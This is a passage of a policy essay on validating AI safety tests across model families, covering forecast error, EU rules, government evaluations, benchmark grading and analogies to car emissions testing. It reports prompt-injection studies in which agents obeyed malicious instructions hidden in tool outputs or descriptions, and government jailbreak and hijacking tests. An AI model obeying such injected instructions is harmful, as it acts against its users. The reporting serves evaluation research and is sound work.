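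This range assumes that the line passes through the average of all families. A line fitted only to OpenAI's models includes whatever is unusual about OpenAI, so the difference between OpenAI and the rival has twice the variance of one family's difference from the average. The standard deviation becomes √(0.32 + 0.09) = 0.64, and the range grows to a factor of 18.

A medical example shows how wide such ranges can be. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* tested a formula for predicting infections in children with cancer who develop a fever. In one attempt at recalibration, the researchers corrected the slope for each study but used one average intercept for all of them. The formula then predicted 1.44 times as many infections as occurred, on average. For a new study, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 2.70, which makes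 an average intercept a poor substitute for one estimated in the new setting.

### Estimating the spread between families

The range depends heavily on τ, and one developer's data contain no information about it. Suppose that each family has its own shift, *u*, so that

$$y = a + bx + u_{\text{family}} + e.$$

With only one family, the analyst can estimate the sum *a* + *u* but not how much of it is *u*. More releases from OpenAI would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show how much another developer's shift might differ from OpenAI's.

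Data from three or four developers give only a very rough estimate of τ. The table assumes that this estimate is 0.4, that shifts are normally distributed, and that the analyst knows each family's shift exactly.

| Families | 95% interval for τ | Resulting range for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 to 2.5 | 5.2 to over 90,000 |
| 4 | 0.23 to 1.5 | 5.5 to 960 |
| 10 | 0.28 to 0.73 | 6.3 to 35 |
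| 20 | 0.30 to 0.58 | 6.9 to 19 |

A factor of 90,000 is implausible, and an analyst could rule it out with outside evidence, such as how much families differ on other tests. The range would then depend largely on that evidence, and the analyst should say so. Developers that distil one another's models would also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives a real example from capability tests. It uses 34 models' scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified to predict their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the line fitted to all ten laboratories, OpenAI's 3.1 above and DeepSeek's 1.9 above, while Anthropic's averaged 6.9 below. The standard deviation of these four averages is 5.4 points, but under the same assumptions the true spread could be anywhere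 from 3 to 20.

### Holding out a whole family

Researchers usually test a forecast by hiding some models at random, fitting the line to the rest and predicting the hidden models' results. This overstates how well the forecast would do on a new family, because most of the hidden models have relatives in the fitting data. To measure performance on a new family, researchers have to fit the line without any models from one family, predict that family's results, and repeat this for each family in turn.

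*ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends models for a given task, follows this approach for several recent families. Its researchers moved every result from those families into the test set. They also used separate models to decide when to stop training, so this decision would not favour models the system had already seen.

The test should also be built without using the family's models. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, used models from five families to help choose its items, then rescored each family on items chosen without that family's models. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, grammar scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, but hardly changed for OpenAI's and Google's. OpenAI's challenging prompts could have a similar bias because they were drawn from its own models' failures. If later OpenAI models share those weaknesses, their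 test rates will be high relative to their real rates, and the line fitted to those models will under-predict the real rates of a rival that doesn't share the weaknesses.

Research on shortening safety tests has mostly split models at random between fitting and testing. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) shortened several benchmarks by at least 80% and kept the rankings of ten randomly chosen test models nearly the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set aside a random quarter of their models for testing, so about 27 of their 36 Qwen models would typically have stayed in the fitting data. Their results for the other Qwen models therefore don't show how the short tests would perform on an unfamiliar family. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that a short test that reproduces a benchmark's results may not predict safety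 in real use.

### Results for unseen families and stronger models

The loss of accuracy when forecasting for a new family varies greatly between studies. The smallest loss is in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, where the best method's typical error for a hidden family was barely higher than the 1.90 for ordinary hidden models. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

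The same method did badly on stronger models. When the researchers fitted it to models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and tested it on the top 30%, the typical error rose from 1.93 to 11.36. Averaging the scores on a random tenth of the questions gave an error of 3.82. The method had learned patterns from the weaker models that did not hold among stronger ones. A new family whose models are about as capable as known ones may therefore be easier to predict than a much more capable release from a familiar developer.

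A change in how models work can make a forecast less accurate than an increase in their strength does. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way models solve easy problems can predict how they will do on hard ones. The best method used an AI judge to compare pairs of solutions, and researchers calibrated its verdicts on models from the previous half-year. For mathematics in early 2025, the average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five of the first reasoning models. The method underestimated the reasoning models' ability, and an error in that direction would be dangerous in a forecast of hacking skill. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. In the study's main tests, however, the method's errors didn't grow as models became stronger than those used for calibration, unlike the errors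 of the other methods.

When Amin left out one laboratory at a time, the average error in predicting science scores from coding scores ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Each extra point in coding went with 1.15 extra points in science for Google's models but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. Each laboratory's slope was fitted to at most ten models, so some of this fivefold difference is probably chance. Correlations within laboratories were above 0.87, compared with 0.72 for all the models together, so a developer could find a strong relation in its own data that predicts other developers' scores poorly.

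Research on scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size and training data, supports asking for one result from a new family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that these laws often differ dramatically between families, but that a single training run from a new family was sometimes enough for an accurate forecast when the researchers took part of the law from earlier work. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) give all families the same slopes but each family its own intercepts, which they can estimate from one model. They say the method's main limitation in prediction is that it usually needs that one model, though a shared intercept did nearly as well for some benchmarks.

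These studies all predict capability. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) held out whole families in a safety test, to predict where a model is weak rather than how often it causes harm. It tested whether 13 agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in either a tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 8.8% of the time when the instructions were in the output and 74.6% when they were in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

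Sakib and colleagues then tried to predict each model's weaker point. When they always tested the output, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time, and a perfect choice for every model would have raised this to 46.5%. Predicting from other families' results gave only 30.5%, worse than always testing the output. Trying both places on just five tasks with the model itself worked better, giving 44.1%, or 73% of the possible gain over always testing the output.

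There is little evidence of this kind for forecasts of harm. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) say that filling gaps in a table of known models and test items is largely solved, but that predicting the responses of an untested model is "at the frontier". The paper excludes safety evaluation because what counts as a correct response depends on context and values.

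### Correcting or replacing the test

Correcting a forecast works when a family's error is steady and has a lasting cause. For example, if another developer's users make dangerous requests ten times as often as OpenAI's, a higher intercept will fix the forecast as long as the users stay the same. Removing the cause is sometimes better. Testers who left out a developer's filter should test again with it on, and those who used a biased grader should replace it.

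A nearly flat slope is a reason to replace the test. With a slope of 0.1, a model that fails the test a tenth as often as another is only about 21% less harmful in real use. Recalibration would then give almost the same forecast for every model in the family, which may be right on average but can't identify the dangerous ones. Before replacing the test, the analyst should check whether the slope is flat only because the scores are noisy, which more test items can fix, or because the models are nearly alike, which adding models with a wider range of scores can fix.

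A line can also be flat because every model gets nearly full marks. The test may still be useful if the responses contain more information than the scores. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, comparing solutions to problems that every model had solved reduced the squared error from 1.37 to 0.26. Nobody has shown that comparing safe responses would work as well for predicting harm.

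Errors are harder to correct when they vary between models in the same family. In Amin's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower in science than the common line predicted, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher. Using Sonnet's error to correct the forecast for Opus would have increased the forecast's error from 3.5 points to 16.6. Applying one model's full error to the next makes forecasts worse on average unless the family's true shift from the line is larger than the scatter within the family.

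Forecast errors found on one set of tasks may also not recur on another. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined forecasts, made before an agent had finished, of whether it would succeed. On one benchmark, the forecasts were miscalibrated for particular models. On a second benchmark, only one of 29 models had a large error, which was too few to confirm the pattern. For GPT-5 mini, no forecast of success on the second benchmark was confident enough to count, so the researchers could not tell whether its earlier error would recur. An analyst should therefore check a correction on a later release and on a different kind of task before relying on it.

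Replacing an evaluation is most urgent when the developer controls the cause of the error. In the earlier example, developer Q's model failed 5% of public items and 15% of private ones. If training on the public items caused that gap, multiplying Q's score by three corrects the forecast for that model. But if Q trains harder on the same items and its next model fails only 1% of them, the corrected figure will be 3%, even if the model would still fail 15% of new items. Truong and Koyejo argue that such gaming becomes a structural problem as more people rely on a benchmark. New private items would remove the advantage, whereas a larger correction would work only until the next release. A correction based on outcomes the developer reports about itself has the same weakness, because the developer could shrink it by using a more lenient grader.

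A new test starts without a prediction line for any family. Testers can fit one without waiting for new outcomes by running the test on older models whose real rates they already know, if the developers still make those models available. They should also keep running the old test for a while, because it may still forecast well for some families after it has failed for another.

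## One regulatory test for every developer

No major official scheme gives every developer's models the same safety test and approves those that meet a single cut-off. European rules let each developer choose its own evaluations and risk limits. American and British government testers compare developers on shared tasks and publish their findings, but they do not approve or reject models. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark comes closest to a single test, with one set of prompts and one grading scale.

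### What the European rules compare

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under the code, each developer evaluates its models, defines its own risk tiers and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can therefore use different tests and limits.

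The Code relies on a direct comparison between models in one place. A developer can skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, give or take a negligible margin.
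- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models, but for another company's model the developer needs all the information a full risk assessment would require, including the weights. Competitors with closed models would not share that information, and even downloadable models rarely come with full details of their training, so nearly all these comparisons will be between models from one developer.

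This rule largely prevents a developer from relying on a rival's good record. It is weaker within a family, where a new training recipe can change how scores relate to harm. The third condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that never compares test results with real use is unlikely to discover any. The reference model may also lack a full assessment, because a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without one unless there are other grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

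The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". But a developer may show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world, without comparing any forecast with an outcome. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, and mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one thing to consider. A developer that took this seriously would keep a record like the one OpenAI has begun for ChatGPT, but a new developer would have no record to consult.

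The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, or to everything the developer's own employees can use. It may also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests.

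These powers would remove several errors that affect some model families more than others. Testers could keep their test items private, read reasoning that a developer normally hides, and get past refusals that conceal what a model can do. However, the access listed in the regulation covers the model and the machines it runs on, not users' conversations. To learn how often harm actually occurs, the Commission would probably have to use its separate power to request information.

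The Commission would also have few developers to learn from. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Even with perfect outcome data from ten of them, the Commission could only roughly estimate how much model families differ.

### How official testers compare developers

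Government testers have had to decide which parts of a test to hold constant. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the shared advice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Britain and the United States. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do.

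A shared grader makes scores comparable only if it is equally accurate for every family, and the graders that Awuni and colleagues studied favoured answers from models in their own family. The guidance calls for testers to check graders for bias but doesn't mention this kind. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, as well as the interpretation of results, so it doesn't address whether equal scores predict equal harm.

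The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, already mixes common and model-specific tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese company, with American and Chinese rivals. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. To test whether outsiders could hijack each model as an agent, CAISI used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best against that model on a separate set of items. It then ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model. It turned off the American models' external safety filters to measure capability and turned them on to measure safeguards.

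Relying on one kind of test item can mislead a regulator. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits, perhaps because those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. A regulator who used only the requests would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported results for it similar to those of models only two months old. The table shows four models' percentage scores on two of CAISI's software tests.

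| Model | Public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | Private test (PortBench) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same public score as DeepSeek and dropped slightly more on the private test, so DeepSeek's large drop may not be a sign of training towards the public test. The private test may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The choice of tests probably also contributes to the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek, since DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its own set in advance.

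CAISI uses a version of item response theory to combine its results, giving each task one difficulty for all 35 models. It chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. The method assumes that no task has differential item functioning (DIF). CAISI has too few models to estimate separate difficulties for each family, but it could at least check whether any family does much better or worse on a benchmark than its overall estimate implies.

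This assumption matters more when a model takes only part of the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 exploit tasks. The estimate has a wider interval because it rests on fewer tasks, but the added width doesn't account for a model being better at other kinds of hacking than at exploits. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result on the benchmark. Yet in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though one without active defenders. A rule that cleared any model without a top result on the exploit tasks would have cleared Kimi K3.

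American guidance is voluntary and includes both customised and common tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes assessments that each organisation customises. That suits a hospital choosing a product, but makes it harder to compare developers. CDO Magazine reports that NIST also has a programme that will give all participating developers common data and scoring methods, and keep the data out of training. Its first tasks involve analysing images in science and public safety.

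### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate grades every system against the same reference result. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference as a combination of two open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, chosen because they did best among such models. A system is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. It is "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violating.

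These ratios of test failures may not match ratios of harm. In OpenAI's rounded figures for violent content, the slope of the prediction line was about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. If some family had that slope on AILuminate, a model that failed the test three times as often as the reference would cause about 1.55 times (3^0.4) as much harm as a model that matched the reference. With a slope of 1, it would cause three times as much. The same grade could therefore correspond to quite different amounts of harm for two developers' customers.

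MLCommons states that its tests have only "negative predictive power", so a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one does not show that a system is safe. The prompts are artificial, and version 1.0 covers only single exchanges. A regulator that licensed a model because of a good grade would be using the tests in a way MLCommons warns against.

Some institutions are nevertheless giving the benchmark a larger role. Two international standards on AI testing now refer to MLCommons benchmarks. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate and backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft make models that the benchmark grades, so a regulator adopting it would want to choose the items and graders itself.

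A regulator would also have to make participation compulsory. The published results omit models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave their models out. Those models would not necessarily have done badly, but developers who expect a bad grade have the most reason to opt out, and a prediction line fitted to the remaining models would not account for theirs.

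### One cut-off or several

One argument for giving every developer the same test and cut-off is fairness. Developers know in advance what they have to achieve, and none can negotiate a softer limit. A single standard is also much simpler to run. A regulator who adjusts scores by model family has to decide which models form a family, which outcomes count and what to do when there are few outcomes. Developers can lobby over each of these decisions, and the richest can hire the most experts to help them.

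Even a regulator immune to lobbying might make better forecasts with one line fitted to all developers' models. Sawyer's results for colleges suggest that a separate line fitted to one developer's two or three models could easily do worse.

The case for validating each family is that a regulator using the same cut-off for all of them can approve the more dangerous of two models. In the invented example used earlier to compare prediction lines, family B's real rates are four times the reference family's at every test rate. Suppose the regulator rejects any model with a test rate above 30 per 100,000.

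| Model | Test rate | Real rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the reference family | 40 | 63 | Rejected |
| From family B | 20 | 126 | Approved |

Both developers took the same test under the same rule, but their users face very different risks. To hold both families to the same real risk, the regulator would need a cut-off of 7.5 for family B. Because safety laws exist to limit harm, a separate cut-off can count as equal treatment if the regulator is supposed to equalise risk rather than test failures.

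Supporters of a common cut-off can fairly object that nobody knows family B's line before its developer releases anything. But applying the reference line to family B also assumes something, that the two families have the same line. The regulator can allow for that uncertainty with a wider margin, without inventing a correction.

The incentive to seek a favourable correction is a more serious problem. Suppose that families' true differences from the common line average zero, with a spread of 0.4 log units. Developers whose risk the line overstates apply for a correction and get an accurate one. The others keep quiet. The average error across all families then becomes

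$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.16 \text{ log units},$$

so the real rates are typically about 1.4 times the forecasts. Every correction the regulator granted was right, and the system as a whole now under-predicts.

Developers could also choose whichever estimation method makes their models look safest. Suppose a developer has ten defensible ways to estimate its correction, each with an independent error of 0.17 log units. If it submits the lowest estimate, the result will on average be too low by 1.54 × 0.17 = 0.26 log units, a factor of 1.8. In practice the ten estimates would share most of their data, so the bias would be smaller, but it would always favour the developer.

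A regulator can remove much of this incentive by applying one published formula to every family, in both directions, whether or not the developer asks. The regulator should set the formula, including how it treats small samples, before seeing any outcomes. Developers would still lobby over the formula, but they would have to do it before knowing whom it would help. They can also lobby over a common test, so a uniform test isn't automatically neutral. A developer of state-space models, for instance, would prefer a test without attacks on a model's running memory.

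### The ban on adjusting scores by race

American employment law may seem to settle the argument for a single cut-off. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer whose test disproportionately screens out one group must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the Act forbids the employer to adjust scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects, but his order did not change the statute.

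The ban was a response to how the US Employment Service reported many applicants' results on a government test battery in the 1980s. It gave them as percentiles within each applicant's own racial or ethnic group, so two people with identical answers could receive different scores. This kept the test from sharply reducing the number of Black and Hispanic applicants whom employers considered. It did not correct for under-prediction, since a single prediction line for all groups tended to over-predict for Black workers.

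But the ban also covers corrections that would make predictions more accurate. Under federal guidelines from 1978, if members of a group performed better or worse on the job than their scores indicated, an employer could replace the test or change how it used the results. Since 1991, employers have not been able to change how they use the results in ways that treat the same score differently by race.

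The main reasons for the ban on scoring applicants by race concern people. Each applicant has a claim to be judged on her own answers, no one chose her race, and official scoring by race can cause resentment and stigma. A model family has no such claim, and its developer chose the training data and method. A correction to its scores is based on the measured results of those choices.

Some of the objections do carry over. A developer that has fixed its safety training could reasonably complain if the regulator judged its new model by the old one's record. The regulator can answer this by letting new outcomes replace old ones quickly, a remedy that has no parallel for race. Developers, unlike job applicants, can also rename a model and present it as the start of a new family, so the regulator has to demand evidence of a model's descent.

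National origin is a bad basis for correction too. CAISI plots separate trends for American and Chinese models, which is useful for following competition between the two countries. But in its tests, GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other open Chinese models. A correction applied to all Chinese models would have been inaccurate for GLM-5.2, and it would have been hard to distinguish from trade policy.

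### The gap between the laboratory and the road

Car regulators have dealt with this problem for longer than AI regulators have. They gave every manufacturer the same laboratory test and later measured how the cars performed on the road.

The best-known failure was specific to Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accused in 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official test and fully controlled emissions only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The British government then tested 37 diesel models and found no such software in other manufacturers' cars. But the models built to the latest standard still emitted about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, more than six times the laboratory limit of 80. Many emission controls worked less well outside test conditions, so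 the test could greatly understate road emissions even without deliberate cheating.

For carbon dioxide emissions, the test's error can depend on the type of engine. Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, and since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry devices that record their fuel consumption. The European Commission's first report on the data, published in March 2024, covered cars registered in 2021.

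| Engine type | Carbon dioxide on the road, compared with the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Diesel | 18% higher |
| Petrol | 24% higher |
| Plug-in hybrid | 3.5 times as high |

An analyst with data only for petrol and diesel cars would have raised every official figure by about 20%. The real figure for plug-in hybrids would still have been almost three times the adjusted one.

Most of the hybrids' error came from an assumption about drivers. The official figure is an average,

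$$\text{official} = sE + (1-s)F,$$

where *E* is the car's emissions when it runs mainly on its battery, *F* is its emissions when it runs on its engine, and *s* is the assumed share of driving on the battery. In an invented example, *E* is zero and *F* is 150 grams per kilometre. If regulators assume that *s* is 80%, the official figure is 30. If drivers seldom charge the car and the true share is 30%, it emits 105. The laboratory could measure both *E* and *F* perfectly and still produce this error.

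Regulators kept the common test but added other checks and revised an assumption behind the official figures. From 2017 they added road tests for nitrogen oxides, at first allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later about 1.5 times. A 2018 law let the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. For plug-in hybrids, rules from 2025 lowered the assumed share of driving on battery power. For a car with an electric range of about 60 kilometres, the share fell from more than 80% to about 54%, with a further cut to about 34% scheduled from 2027. In the invented example, these shares would raise the official figure to 69 and then 99, close to the real figure of 105.

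This correction is a good model for AI because it applies to every car with the property that causes the error, whoever made it. An equivalent rule might require testers to run looped language models at every loop count customers can choose. Corrections for individual manufacturers are harder to defend, but EU law also required the Commission to study whether to use on-road data to adjust each manufacturer's official average, starting in 2030.

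The precedent is less encouraging about speed, because eight years passed between the new laboratory test and the first change to the hybrids' figures. A delay that long would matter more for AI, since a developer may release several models in a year, while a car design stays on sale for years. Cars also have built-in meters, which open-weight models lack.

### A regulator's choices

A regulator could keep a common set of items and add probes designed for each family, much as CAISI does. The common items allow comparisons, and the probes test for weaknesses that a family's architecture or training makes likely. Testers should put equal effort into each family's probes. Even then, probes produce false alarms. If each probe has an independent 5% chance of flagging a sound model, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 probes will flag it. A flag should therefore lead to further tests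 and not count directly towards the score.

Tailoring prompts to each model also uses up test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. Keeping a quarter of 300 items leaves 75, which doubles the standard error of the failure rate compared with using all 300. The regulator has to write more items or accept a less precise score.

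To validate the forecasts, the regulator needs data on outcomes. The incident reports that Samwald and colleagues require, such as those due within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach or ten days of a death, are not enough because such events are too rare to fit a line to. The regulator would need each developer to report, in confidence, how often its models produce each kind of harm, using common definitions and a common grader. If the rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, the developer would have to grade about a million turns to find 100 cases, which would put the estimate within about 20% of the true rate.

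This would cost developers money and expose some private conversations to more automated reading. It would also rely on developers to report honestly. Checking a random sample by hand would hardly help, because 10,000 turns would contain about one harmful case. An inspector would have to run their own grader on all million turns, preferably on the developer's computers so that the conversations stay there. For open-weight models, the regulator could get reports only from companies that host them, whose users might differ from people who run the models elsewhere.

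The regulator also has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. If it applies the limit to the upper end of each forecast's range, a developer with a less certain forecast needs a lower one to pass. Suppose the limit is 50 harmful cases per 100,000. Under the invented spread between families used earlier, the upper end for a family without measured outcomes is 9.5 times the forecast, so the forecast could be no higher than about 5. The corrected forecast could be almost 9 after one measured outcome and nearly 12 after five. Every family faces the same limit on risk, and developers benefit from supplying data.

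The rule mainly burdens new developers and their would-be customers. A new family's model with a forecast of 10 would fail, although it would have about a 92% chance of being under the limit. Established companies might welcome that. The regulator could reduce the burden by allowing a limited release, which would provide the missing outcome data while exposing fewer people. Samwald and colleagues list staged access as a safety measure. But a small release would reveal little about rare catastrophes, so this approach suits common harms better than biological weapons.

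Finally, the regulator has to decide when an old validation expires. The Code requires a developer to update its report to the Commission's AI Office if further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use have materially changed what a model can do or tends to do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A regulator could also require a check of the prediction line when the architecture or safety recipe changes, even if the scores stay the same. It could keep using the earlier outcomes, but with a wider range. In the invented example, the range after five outcomes is a factor of 4.3 in either direction. If a new recipe typically shifts a family's line by 0.2 log units, that factor grows to about 5.6, nearly what it was after one outcome.

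Frequent revalidation would be slow. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer with six major updates a year would spend at least 120 working days on evaluations if it couldn't run them alongside other work. It might bundle its changes into fewer releases, which could delay safety fixes. The regulator could let urgent fixes through at once and check them afterwards, but it would have to decide which changes qualify.
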